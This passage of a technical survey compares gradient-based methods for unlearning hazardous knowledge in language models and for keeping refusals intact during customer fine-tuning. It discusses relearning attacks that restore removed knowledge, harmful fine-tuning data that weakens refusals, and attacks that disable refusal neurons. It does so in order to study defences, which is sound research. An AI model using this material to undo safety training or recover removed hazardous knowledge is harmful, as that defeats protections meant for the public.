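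Dine and colleagues blame that failure on noise, since the signs of the true gradients may differ even when they match on a batch. The failure may also come from applying the mask to the sum of the unlearning and retain gradients, which they weight 0.05 and 0.95. Where the signs differ, the mask also removes the retain gradient, which would have repaired the damage. MUDMAN masks only the unlearning gradient and trains on the retain set separately, so their result doesn't directly apply to it.

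### Alternatives to masking

A sign rule can also keep the repair. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAGO, which uses the forget gradient where the signs agree and the retain gradient where they differ. In the four-weight example, this gives (2, -1, -1, -1), which makes progress of 5 on the protected loss but only 1 on the target loss. In other cases, the target loss could rise.

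Xiao and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to compare SAGO with projection and with a plain sum of the two losses. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on MMLU. After unlearning with one of the forget losses they tested, it scored 26.7% with the sum (close to the 25% expected from guessing), 56.4% with projection and 57.4% with SAGO. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to between 26% and 29% in each case. Projection therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over the sum, and the sign rule added one point. The sum may also be a weak baseline, because they adjusted the loss weights mainly to match forgetting across methods. These scores come from straight after unlearning, so they don't show whether the knowledge would return.

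*Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* tries to prevent conflicts instead of correcting them. It takes a trial step of size α on the retain loss and then evaluates the forget loss, here a loss to minimise, at the new weights. To first order, the result is

L_f(w - α∇L_r) ≈ L_f(w) - α(∇L_f · ∇L_r)

Minimising this expression favours weights where the two gradients point the same way. On CIFAR-10, with a random tenth of the data to forget, the method differed from a retrained model by an average of 0.89 points over four measures, while SalUn differed by 2.15. With half of the data to forget, SalUn was slightly closer, at 2.18 points compared with 2.62.

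Other methods use projection as one part of a larger procedure. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) projects the forget gradient when it conflicts with the retain gradient, and changes only the layer where the two datasets' activations overlap least. Without the projection, MMLU accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.4% and forgetting stayed the same. Replacing the forget loss with a simpler one did much more harm, raising accuracy on the hazardous questions from 27.5% to 50.7%.

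*MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar projection to LoRA weights, then removes some of the LoRA directions most active on the forget set and trains further to repair the damage. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model forgot 77.4% of the target facts and kept 71.6% of the others. With fine-tuning on the retain set alone, it forgot just as many but kept only 35.2% of the others. All four versions in the ablation include the projection, so the projection's own contribution is unknown.

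*BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reverses the priority, arguing that forgetting has to come first when the law requires a developer to remove some data. It treats unlearning as a bilevel problem, minimising the retain loss only among weights that already minimise the forget loss. In practice, each step removes the retain gradient's component along the forget gradient, then adds a multiple of the forget gradient. The paper tests this on the losses of RMU, a standard method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 31.2% to 26.9%, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 57%.

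FALCON, which protects the retain loss, scored almost the same on the same model, with 26.7% on the biology questions and 57.4% on MMLU. The comparison is loose because the two methods use different forget losses, but it gives little reason to think that the choice of gradient to project determines the outcome. FALCON's ablation suggests that the choice of forget loss matters more.

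## Should a method select weights, directions or modules?

A sign mask treats each weight separately, so its result depends on the coordinates used to describe the model. Suppose a model has two weights, with target gradient (1, 1) and protected gradient (1, -0.5). The plain step makes progress of 2 on the target loss and 0.5 on the protected loss. The mask updates only the first weight, so target progress falls to 1.

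If we describe the same model with axes turned by 45 degrees, the target gradient becomes about (1.41, 0) and the protected gradient about (0.35, -1.06). Their lengths and dot product don't change. The gradients now have the same sign in the first coordinate, and the target gradient is zero in the second, so the mask keeps all of the target progress. Projection depends only on lengths and dot products, so it gives the same step in either description.

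The choice of coordinates matters even more when the gradients conflict. In the earlier example, a sign mask blocked both weights, although projection could still make progress. If one axis lies almost, but not exactly, along the protected gradient, the mask can drop only the conflicting component and make about as much progress as projection.

### When are a network's coordinates arbitrary?

Some parts of a transformer have no natural coordinates. An attention head's scores for pairs of tokens depend only on the product of its query and key weight matrices, so rotating both matrices together changes the individual weights but not the model's behaviour. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that an update rule can't respect this symmetry if it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry. Gradient descent does respect it. The proof covers rules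 that use one gradient, but the two-weight example shows that the sign mask has the same problem.

Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function in different coordinates. Under Adam, which scales each weight separately, the two models diverged at the first step. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. The thin matrices in LoRA can also be rotated without changing the function, so a sign mask on them would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

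MLP neurons are different, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and rotating them would change its behaviour. The MLP's inputs come from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The stream's coordinates are arbitrary in theory too, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) finds that they aren't in practice and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer. A mask on MLP weights, such as MUDMAN's, therefore works in coordinates that have some meaning, which may be part of why it helps.

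### Why disruption runs along rows and columns

In a linear layer, one token's weight gradient is the outer product g aᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output and a is its input activation. A large entry in a therefore affects a whole column of this matrix, and a large entry in g affects a whole row. The gradient for a batch is the sum of these matrices over all tokens.

The dot product between two tokens' weight gradients also splits into two factors:

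(g aᵀ) · (h bᵀ) = (g · h)(a · b)

Two tokens can conflict in this layer only if both their inputs and their output gradients overlap, so removing either overlap removes the conflict. Masking individual weights breaks up the row-and-column pattern. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix of ones is a single outer product, but setting one entry to zero leaves a matrix that can only be written as a sum of two. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) describes a similar effect in optimisers, where coordinate-wise rules tend to add noise in many directions even when the gradient has only a few.

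In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) looked at this pattern in a small language model. The gradient for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the gradient for unlearning that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but only 0.04 with the gradient for the same Paris fact in Portuguese. Most of the gradient evidently came from the wording of the sentence and the general idea of a capital.

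They then compared two masks on the Paris update, one that removed individual weights and one that removed whole rows and columns. Both used a control fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to predict which changes would do damage. They measured disruption on the Madrid fact and useful transfer on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. The ratio of disruption to transfer was 33% with the per-weight mask and 5% with the row-and-column mask.

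The comparison illustrates the outer-product argument well, but it tests unlearning on only one fact in one weight matrix, and its control was also a single fact. MUDMAN averages its retain gradient over many batches, so its mask might do better than 33%.

Rows and columns are still coordinates, and a single activation often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so CIR removes directions instead. It finds the principal components of the activations and output gradients, which are the directions in which they vary most. Before computing each update, it projects out the average and the top 24 components of the activations, and does the same with the top 36 components of the output gradients.

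On WMDP's biology questions, CIR reduced accuracy after relearning 80 times as much as the best baseline did, even though the baselines were allowed to raise the loss on Wikipedia text by 3% and CIR was allowed only 0.1%. In 50 other runs, relearning mostly undid the forgetting that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, while earlier forgetting survived. Sondej and Yang chose that threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models.

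### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, developed this idea into a method with a single weight update. The conference EACL 2027 has accepted the paper. The method works as follows:

1. Train a LoRA addition on the forget set for one epoch, to bring out behaviour that the model normally suppresses.
2. With the addition active, go through the forget set once and add up the unlearning gradients for each MLP weight matrix, without changing the weights.
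3. Remove the addition and apply SVD to each total, keeping the top 512 directions.
4. Shrink the strongest directions, on both the input and the output side.
5. Subtract a multiple of the result from the original weights.

The LoRA addition in step 1 has a similar purpose to MUDMAN's adversary. Leaving it out made no difference for WMDP, but reduced the gain from unlearning by 14% to 66% on the other datasets.

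Sondej and colleagues call step 4 soft collapse. For an activation a, with top directions v_i and singular values λ_i, it is

a' = a - Σ (1 - λ_min/λ_i)(a · v_i)v_i

where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 singular values. The formula multiplies the component along v_i by λ_min/λ_i. Suppose there were only three directions, with singular values 100, 10 and 1. Collapsing the input side would make all three equal to 1, and collapsing the output side as well would change them to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The direction that dominated the original gradient therefore contributes least to the final update.

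This version of RepSelect assumes, without measuring gradient conflict, that the strongest forget directions are shared with the retain set and that relearning easily repairs them. To test this, Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each update to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B lay along the leading forget directions. The 50 strongest directions accounted for 34% of a relearning attack's update, 33% to 41% of the baselines' updates and about 6% of RepSelect's. RepSelect's low share mostly follows from the soft collapse formula, so better evidence comes from runs that confined unlearning to one band of directions at a time. Unlearning in weaker bands generally produced more forgetting, and relearning reversed less of it.

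The paper describes the weaker directions as specific to the forget set, which is doubtful. In the same layer, the ten strongest directions account for 19.3% of the variance in the forget activations and 4.5% in the retain activations, a ratio of 4.3. For the last hundred directions measured, the shares are 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. By this measure, the strongest directions are the most specific to the forget set. A sounder reason to avoid them is that each carries about 12 times as much retain variance as a weak one, so changing the weights along it disturbs more of the model's other behaviour.

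The main experiments covered five datasets: WMDP's biology questions, WMDP's cybersecurity questions, facts about real people, answers that encourage cruelty to animals, and sycophancy. The three models had between 8 and 16 billion parameters. Unlearning stopped when KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities had moved from the original model's, reached 0.01 on Wikipedia text. The experiments used 30 trials to tune each method's settings. After unlearning, an attacker trained the model for ten epochs on related data that excluded the test questions.

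In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answer after a relearning attack 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines did. The multiples are large partly because the baselines reduced it so little. For Llama on WMDP's biology questions, the average probability of the answer's tokens after the attack was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% with the widely used baseline NPO, and 3.8% with RepSelect.

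The absolute results are much weaker for tendencies than for knowledge. The table shows the average probability per token of the unwanted answers.

| Model and dataset | Original model | After RepSelect | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 16.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, biology | 6.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama, cruelty to animals | 15.6% | 12.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen, cruelty to animals | 12.8% | 9.0% | 18.3% |

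After relearning, both models were more likely to give the harmful answers about cruelty to animals than they had been before unlearning. Sondej and colleagues compare them with an original model that has gone through the same attack, and find that the probability of each token is 13% lower. This compounds over a 50-token answer, making that exact answer about a thousand times less likely. But a model can express cruelty in many other words, so this is weak evidence that the tendency has gone. Sondej and Yang had anticipated this difficulty, because the representations behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text, and CIR treats common representations as irrelevant.

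On Llama and the biology questions, RepSelect kept its lead even with 30 times the KL budget, so the small budget isn't the only reason for that lead. After relearning, the baselines stayed above 11%, while RepSelect reached 0.5%. However, RepSelect's MMLU accuracy fell from 71% to 49% at the larger budget, so it depends on a strict limit.

RepSelect changes only MLP weights, and its experiments used forget sets of at most 894 examples, far fewer than broad removal of hazardous knowledge would need. Attacks designed around RepSelect recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did, but they were tested on at most two models and two datasets. None of the five baselines uses a sign mask, so only the Paris example directly compares selecting weights with selecting directions.

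### The best step for a fixed cost

Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that uses the retain set's gradients to find the directions and divides by the squared singular values. They justify this with a short derivation.

Suppose the protected objective is to keep the model's outputs on the retain set as they are. Any change from the starting weights can only make this worse, so its gradient there is zero and a first-order check detects no conflict. The cost of a small change d comes from curvature:

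cost ≈ ½ dᵀHd

H is the curvature matrix, with one entry for every pair of weights. If a is the target gradient, the step should make -a · d as large as possible at a fixed cost. At the best step, the gradient of the progress must be a multiple of the gradient of the cost, so -a = μHd for some positive μ. Solving for the step gives

d = -(1/μ)H⁻¹a

The best step is therefore the target gradient multiplied by the inverse of the retain curvature. If the weights don't interact, this means dividing each entry of the gradient by the curvature for that weight. With curvature (100, 1) and target gradient (10, 2), the step is (0.1, 2). The table scales three steps so that each increases the retain loss by 2.5.

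| Rule | Amount subtracted from the weights | Target progress |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step | (0.22, 0.04) | 2.3 |
| First weight frozen | (0, 2.24) | 4.5 |
| Inverse curvature | (0.1, 2) | 5 |

Nearly all of the harm the plain step is allowed to do comes from changing the first weight, which has the larger gradient but does much more harm for the same size of change. Freezing that weight gives most of the available benefit, and the inverse-curvature step gains a little more by changing it slightly.

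This rule doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates if it uses the full curvature matrix, but it does if it uses only a separate curvature for each weight. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and their off-diagonal entry is 0.99. Raising both weights by 1 increases the loss by 1.99, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 increases it by 0.01. Without the off-diagonal entry, the estimated increase would be 1 for both changes.

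The full matrix is far too large to store. For one 4,096 by 4,096 layer, it would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the outer-product structure to replace it with two matrices of the same size as the layer. One, A, is the average of aaᵀ over the retain activations, and the other, S, is the average of ggᵀ over the output gradients. If M is the layer's target gradient, the best step is then proportional to

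S⁻¹MA⁻¹

RepSelect's recommended variant approximates this formula, because the squared singular values of the retain gradient roughly match the largest eigenvalues of A and S. In tests without the LoRA step, it beat a version that used forget gradients and the same squared scaling on all three datasets outside WMDP. For facts about real people on Qwen, the probability after relearning was 23.8% with the recommended variant and 37.5% with the forget-gradient version. On WMDP, the two were within 0.8 points of each other. The main results, including the 4-to-40-fold advantage, come from the original version.

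### Gauss-Newton unlearning

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, apply the inverse-curvature step more directly. Their method, K-FADE, fits the K-FAC matrices on retain data, multiplies the forget gradient by their inverses, and scales the result so that each step changes the retain outputs by about the same amount. It also adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature, because a direction with almost no measured curvature would otherwise get a very large step, even if the low value were an estimation error.

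Eight such steps lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, and its MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 57.2%. RMU produced almost the same scores on both tests, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions about 45% less, as measured by KL divergence.

McKinney and colleagues also compared ways of estimating curvature on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. Estimating a separate curvature for each weight worked substantially worse than K-FAC. It could eventually reach a high forgetting score, but only by damaging the model's other abilities. This is better evidence than the Paris example that methods should account for how weights interact.

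K-FADE still considerably damaged knowledge close to the forget set. After it removed a tenth of the authors from a different model, that model scored 0.52 on reproducing answers about the remaining authors, compared with 0.98 for a model retrained without the removed authors. SimNPO, the strongest earlier method, scored 0.44.

After K-FADE, 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents also restored nearly all of the model's accuracy on the biology questions. This result is hard to reconcile with *RepSelect*'s claim that the choice of directions determines whether forgetting lasts, since K-FADE also favours directions that matter little for retained behaviour. The two methods differ in their loss, number of steps, choice of layers and use of LoRA, and the papers measure recovery differently. Until someone tests both methods against the same attack, it isn't clear which difference matters.

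A developer who controls the weights can also store an unlearning update and reapply it after fine-tuning. When McKinney and colleagues did this with K-FADE, it restored part of the forgetting and took almost no compute.

### A mask in better coordinates

Masks can work well when the coordinates match the curvature. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mask for model editing, which changes particular facts in a model. It rotates each layer's gradient into the principal directions of the two K-FAC matrices, sets the components with high curvature to zero, and rotates the result back. In the two-weight example, this would mean freezing the weight with high curvature.

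After 3,000 edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 80.5% of the edited questions, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. With ordinary fine-tuning, it gave the new answer to only 46.8% of the edited questions, and its mathematics score fell to 50.0%.

Ikram and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the protected directions in a network small enough for them to compute the exact curvature. K-FAC came fairly close to the exact method. Protecting only directions of the layer inputs, as GPM does in continual learning, gave a worse trade-off. This approach blocks any change to a layer's outputs on the protected data, including changes that wouldn't affect the loss.

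### Spectral Saliency

These curvature methods protect the model's retained behaviour without measuring whether the two objectives agree. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure gradient conflict separately for each direction. They add a layer's forget gradient F and retain gradient R, both taken from losses to be minimised, and apply SVD to the sum. For each resulting input direction v, they define alignment as the cosine between Fv and Rv.

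In practice, the method doesn't compute these cosines, because that would require separate gradients and more computation. It keeps the 70% of directions with the largest singular values and drops the rest, on the grounds that a small singular value can indicate cancellation. For example, if Fv and Rv each have length 1 but their sum has length 0.5, the cosine between them must be -0.875.

Fv + Rv can be large even when the objectives conflict. If Fv has length 10 and Rv has length 1 but points the opposite way, the sum has length 9, so the method would probably keep this direction even though the objectives conflict completely along it. Bai and colleagues prove that better-aligned directions have larger singular values, but only under extra assumptions, including a limit on how unequal the two gradients can be.

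The gains over SalUn were mostly modest. When an image classifier had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the average difference from a retrained model fell from 1.21 to 1.10 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, it fell from 7.40 to 5.35, but test accuracy dropped by two points. For a language model, the combined score for forgetting and usefulness improved in five of six TOFU settings.

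Spectral Saliency keeps the strongest directions of the combined gradient, while RepSelect suppresses the strongest directions of the forget gradient alone, so the two results don't contradict each other. The methods also have different aims. Bai and colleagues score their models immediately after unlearning, when changes to strong, shared directions can look successful even if relearning would quickly reverse them.

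### How much does the choice of module matter?

Selecting directions still leaves open which layers to change. Sondej and Yang searched over layers in a 32-layer model using Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text away from their original values. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after relearning, so lower is better. "MLP loss" is their own version, which acts on the outputs of the MLP blocks.

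| Method | Layers 0-6 | 6-12 | 12-18 | 18-24 | 24-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 55.2% | 57.2% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| CIR with Circuit Breakers | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| CIR with MLP loss | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

Without CIR, the choice of layers made almost no difference. Once CIR had removed the common directions, the choice of layers changed the result by around ten points. In this experiment, choosing modules helped mainly when combined with choosing directions.

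Choosing too few modules can also limit how much a model learns. In the model-editing tests, fine-tuning one carefully chosen layer preserved general abilities about as well as CrispEdit, which changed five layers. With 3,000 edits, the single-layer method gave the new answer to 69.5% of the questions. At 10,000 edits, its performance dropped sharply, while CrispEdit's did not. Ikram and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited capacity of one layer.

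## Can gradient checks preserve safety during later fine-tuning?

When a company fine-tunes its model on a customer's data, the customer's task is the target objective and refusing harmful requests is the protected one. Unlike most users of continual learning, the company still has the original model and can write its own safety examples. But it doesn't control the customer's data, which may contain harmful examples by accident or on purpose.

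### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if every example is harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) mentions two explanations from earlier work, that safety training may be brittle or that the original model may resist it. The fine-tuning data may also contribute, because most customer datasets show the model answering every request, so nothing in them rewards a refusal.

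An extreme case comes from guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%, while LlamaGuard's rose from 5% to 15%.

These figures should be treated with some caution because the test used 20 harmful prompts and detected refusals by keyword, which seems a poor fit for classifiers. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying. Granite Guardian's training may also have failed more generally, and the model probably lost much more than its ability to refuse. Its outputs became incoherent, and at its last layer the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to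 zero.

Researchers disagree about whether gradient conflict explains the damage from harmless data. Yi and colleagues found no conflict on such data. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that safety and task gradients often point in opposing directions. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) saw negative dot products in a large fraction of steps while training a model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. These papers use different safety losses, and the choice of loss can change the sign of the cosine.

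### Why a fixed weight on safety data fails

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples into the customer's data, which amounts to minimising the customer's loss plus ρ times the safety loss, for some fixed ρ. Let a be the gradient of the customer's loss and b the gradient of the safety loss. Per unit of learning rate, a step on the sum lowers the safety loss by

a · b + ρ‖b‖²

Suppose a share h of the customer's data is harmful, with gradient c, and the harmless part has no first-order effect on safety. Then a · b equals h(c · b), which becomes more negative in proportion to h, while the second term, ρ‖b‖², stays the same. If c · b is -5 and ρ‖b‖² is 1, the safety loss falls at a rate of 0.75 when 5% of the data is harmful and rises at a rate of 0.25 when 25% is harmful.

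The safety gradient also shrinks as the model fits the safety examples. If its length halves, the first term halves but the second falls to a quarter. Mixing therefore protects least while the model is still safe, and the safety loss must rise before the safety gradient is long enough to stop the drift. A larger ρ would help, but the company doesn't know in advance how much of the data is harmful, and a value chosen for the worst case could slow learning on harmless tasks.

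### SafeGrad

SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues' method, repeats these steps:

1. Compute the customer gradient a on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the alignment gradient b on a batch of safety examples. The loss is the KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities to the current model's.
3. If a · b is negative, remove the component of a that lies along b.
4. Update the weights with a + ρb, where ρ is 1 by default.

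The KL loss changes what a conflict means. Like any objective of keeping a model's outputs as they are, this loss has a gradient of zero at the starting weights. Once the weights have moved by a small amount d, the gradient is approximately Fd, where F is the matrix of Fisher information on the safety examples. After one unprotected step, d is -ηa. If the customer gradient hasn't changed, its dot product with the alignment gradient is then

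-η aᵀFa

This is never positive, so customer data that keeps pushing the weights in the same direction will conflict with the alignment gradient as soon as it changes the model's outputs on the safety examples, whether or not the data is harmful.

For example, suppose a model has two weights with Fisher information 100 and 1, the customer gradient is (10, 2), and the learning rate is 0.01. The first step moves the weights by (-0.1, -0.02). At this new point, the alignment gradient is (-10, -0.02), and its cosine with the customer gradient is about -0.98. Projection changes the customer gradient to about (0, 1.98), so training can keep changing the second weight but not the first, which has far more effect on the safety examples.

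With a plain KL penalty, the model drifts until the two gradients balance, so a stronger customer gradient pushes it further. SafeGrad's update never raises the KL loss on the current safety batch to first order, however long the customer gradient is. (The earlier caveats about curvature and AdamW still apply.)

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 1,000 examples. Most were film reviews to classify by sentiment, and the rest were harmful requests with harmful answers. Each defence that needed safety data had 100 safety examples. Harmfulness is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test prompts for which a classifier flagged the model's response as unsafe.

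| Harmful share of data | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, mixing | Harmfulness, SafeGrad | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, mixing | Accuracy, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
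| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Mixing was as good as SafeGrad at 5% but quickly got worse above that, while SafeGrad barely changed. SafeGrad lowered accuracy by about half a point. Results were similar on two larger models. SafeGrad's average harmfulness was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 31.6% and 30.3% for mixing. On school mathematics problems, SafeGrad was more accurate than undefended fine-tuning (66.2% versus 60.0%). All of these runs included some harmful data, so they don't test protection against the slower damage from wholly harmless data.

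Yi and colleagues also ran SafeGrad with an ordinary loss on written refusals in place of the KL loss. With 10 safety examples, harmfulness was 31.5% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the KL loss. They attribute the difference to the amount of information in each example. A written refusal specifies one correct token at each position, while the original model supplies a probability for every possible token.

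With 100 safety examples and 20% harmful data, harmfulness was 32.7% with mixing, 11.7% with projection and the ordinary loss, and 4.4% with projection and the KL loss. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% may not be due to projection alone, because the weight on safety also changed. Adding 100 safety examples to 1,000 customer examples gives an effective ρ of about 0.1, whereas SafeGrad uses 1.

That difference could matter more than the projection. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the measured cosine between the customer and safety gradients was only -0.05. At that angle, a plain sum with ρ = 1 raises the safety loss only if the customer gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. With ρ = 0.1, twice as long is enough. This arithmetic shows that mixing was a weak baseline, but not that projection is unnecessary. The customer gradient could still be more than 20 times as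 long, because the safety gradient is close to zero whenever the model is close to the original.

When Yi and colleagues raised SafeGrad's ρ from 0.5 to 100, harmfulness fell from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. They didn't vary the weight on the mixed-in data, and none of their comparisons uses the KL loss without projection. *Selective Generalization* lists a KL penalty, extra weight on alignment data and gradient projection as separate methods to compare, which is the design needed here.

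SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning and 14.4 for SafeGrad with the ordinary loss. Much of the extra usage comes from running the original model at every step. A company could probably reduce it by computing the original model's outputs on the 100 safety examples once and storing them.

### SPF

SafeGrad projects against one direction, the gradient of the average safety loss. SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, projects against a whole subspace. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, describe the rule. SPF extracts a small number of directions from the safety gradients and, when the safety and customer gradients conflict, removes the customer gradient's components along all of them. If the columns of V are these directions, perpendicular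 and of length 1, the new gradient is

a - VVᵀa

When there is no conflict, SPF leaves the customer gradient unchanged. It therefore combines SafeGrad's test with a projection like the one OGD or GPM uses in continual learning.

For example, suppose two safety examples have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the customer gradient is (-3, 1, 2). Its dot product with the average safety gradient, (0.5, 0.5, 0), is -1. SafeGrad projects the customer gradient to (-2, 2, 2), which leaves the average safety loss unchanged to first order but raises the first example's loss and lowers the second's. SPF removes both safety directions, leaving (0, 0, 2), which changes neither loss to first order. First-order progress on the customer's task is 12 with SafeGrad and 4 with SPF, partly because SPF discards the component that would have helped the second example.

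SPF is practical only if a few directions are enough to represent the safety gradients. Zhang and colleagues find that these gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while task gradients spread over many more directions. Part of this difference may come from the length of the examples. Each token adds one outer product to a layer's gradient, so the gradient from a 60-token example spans at most 60 directions in a layer that has 4,096. Short, similar refusals would tend to produce lower-rank gradients than long, varied answers, regardless of what the two datasets teach.

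They also report that a single safety example is enough to estimate the dominant direction, possibly because refusals usually open with similar words. In that case, the direction may mainly represent how a refusal begins. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, also use one example, but to repair a model that has already been fine-tuned.

The SPF paper reports that the method preserves performance on the customer's task and recovers nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data is adversarial. The paper also proves that training on the task converges and that safety drift stays bounded.

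### NeuronGuard

NeuronGuard deals with a different threat. Gao and colleagues want the finished model to withstand later attacks, including ones that switch off the neurons on which its refusals most depend. Their method fits a simple classifier at each layer to find those neurons, and refits it regularly as the weights change. The safety loss then has three parts:

- a loss for failing to refuse harmful requests;
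- the same loss with the identified neurons set to zero;
- the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without those neurons.

The second part also trains other neurons to produce refusals. When the safety and customer gradients conflict, NeuronGuard chooses one at random, projects it to remove the component that opposes the other, and adds the two. Gao and colleagues choose at random so that neither objective has priority throughout the run. To avoid shrinking the update unnecessarily, they project only one gradient, whereas PCGrad would project both.

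Choosing at random which gradient to project weakens SafeGrad's guarantee. In the four-weight example, projecting the customer (target) gradient gave progress of 13.75 on the task and 4 on safety. Projecting the safety gradient instead gives 15 and 2.93, so either choice is acceptable. But if the customer gradient were ten times as long, progress on safety would be 4 with the first choice and about -6.07 with the second. Averaged over the random choice, the safety loss would rise.

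Projecting the safety gradient doesn't change the customer gradient, which still opposes the original safety gradient. Giving each gradient an equal chance of being projected therefore doesn't protect the two objectives equally when the gradients differ greatly in length. Always projecting the customer gradient better suits a company that has to keep refusals intact whatever data a customer uploads.

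### FW-SSR

Conflict can also set the strength of a penalty, with no projection at all. Hossain and colleagues do this in FW-SSR (Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization), their method for guard models. At several layers, they find 32 directions that capture the variation in the activations and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The method then penalises changes along those directions, measured from the original model's activations, with more weight on some directions than others. (Despite the name, these weights are average squared activations, which is not what Fisher information usually means.)

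The training loss is the task loss plus λ times this penalty. Every 20 steps, FW-SSR measures the cosine s between the gradients of the task loss and the penalty, and computes

λ_new = λ(1 - ½s)

It keeps λ_new between 0.0001 and 1, then sets λ to 95% of its old value plus 5% of λ_new. The table shows the effect of one adjustment when neither limit applies.

| Cosine | λ_new | λ after smoothing |
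|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned) | 0.5λ | 0.975λ |
| 0 (perpendicular) | λ | λ |
| -1 (opposed) | 1.5λ | 1.025λ |

The smoothing makes the adjustment very weak. With 2,000 examples, an effective batch size of 32 and three passes through the data, training takes about 190 steps, and λ is adjusted only nine times. Even if the gradients were exactly opposed every time, λ would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.125. At a cosine of -0.16, the most negative that Yi and colleagues measured, it would reach about 0.104. FW-SSR was therefore in effect a fixed-weight penalty in these experiments.

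FW-SSR, which uses a penalty with an adaptive weight, did help preserve safety during fine-tuning. Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75% with FW-SSR and 0% without it. WildGuard's was 20% with it and 5% without, and LlamaGuard's was 25% with it and 15% without. On four benchmarks of harmful requests, the attack success rate against WildGuard was 3.6% with FW-SSR, compared with 17.1% after undefended fine-tuning and 9.2% for the original model. But Hossain and colleagues compare FW-SSR only with the original and undefended models, so the results don't show how much the adaptive weight adds to the penalty. They also don't report accuracy on the new task, so we don't know whether the penalty reduces it.

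Even if λ adjusted much faster, the rule would still differ from projection. Raising λ strengthens the pull back towards the original activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the next step will be safe, because a large task gradient can outweigh the penalty until λ has risen enough.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares the four methods with mixing.

| Method | Priority when gradients conflict | Extra data | Extra computation |
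|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Depends on a fixed weight | Safety examples | Training on those examples |
| SafeGrad | Safety | 100 safety examples; 10 also worked well | A second gradient and the original model's outputs at each step |
| SPF | Safety | As little as one safety example | Safety gradients and their main directions |
| NeuronGuard | Chosen at random | Harmful and harmless prompts | Separate gradients, a second run of the model with neurons off, and refitted classifiers |
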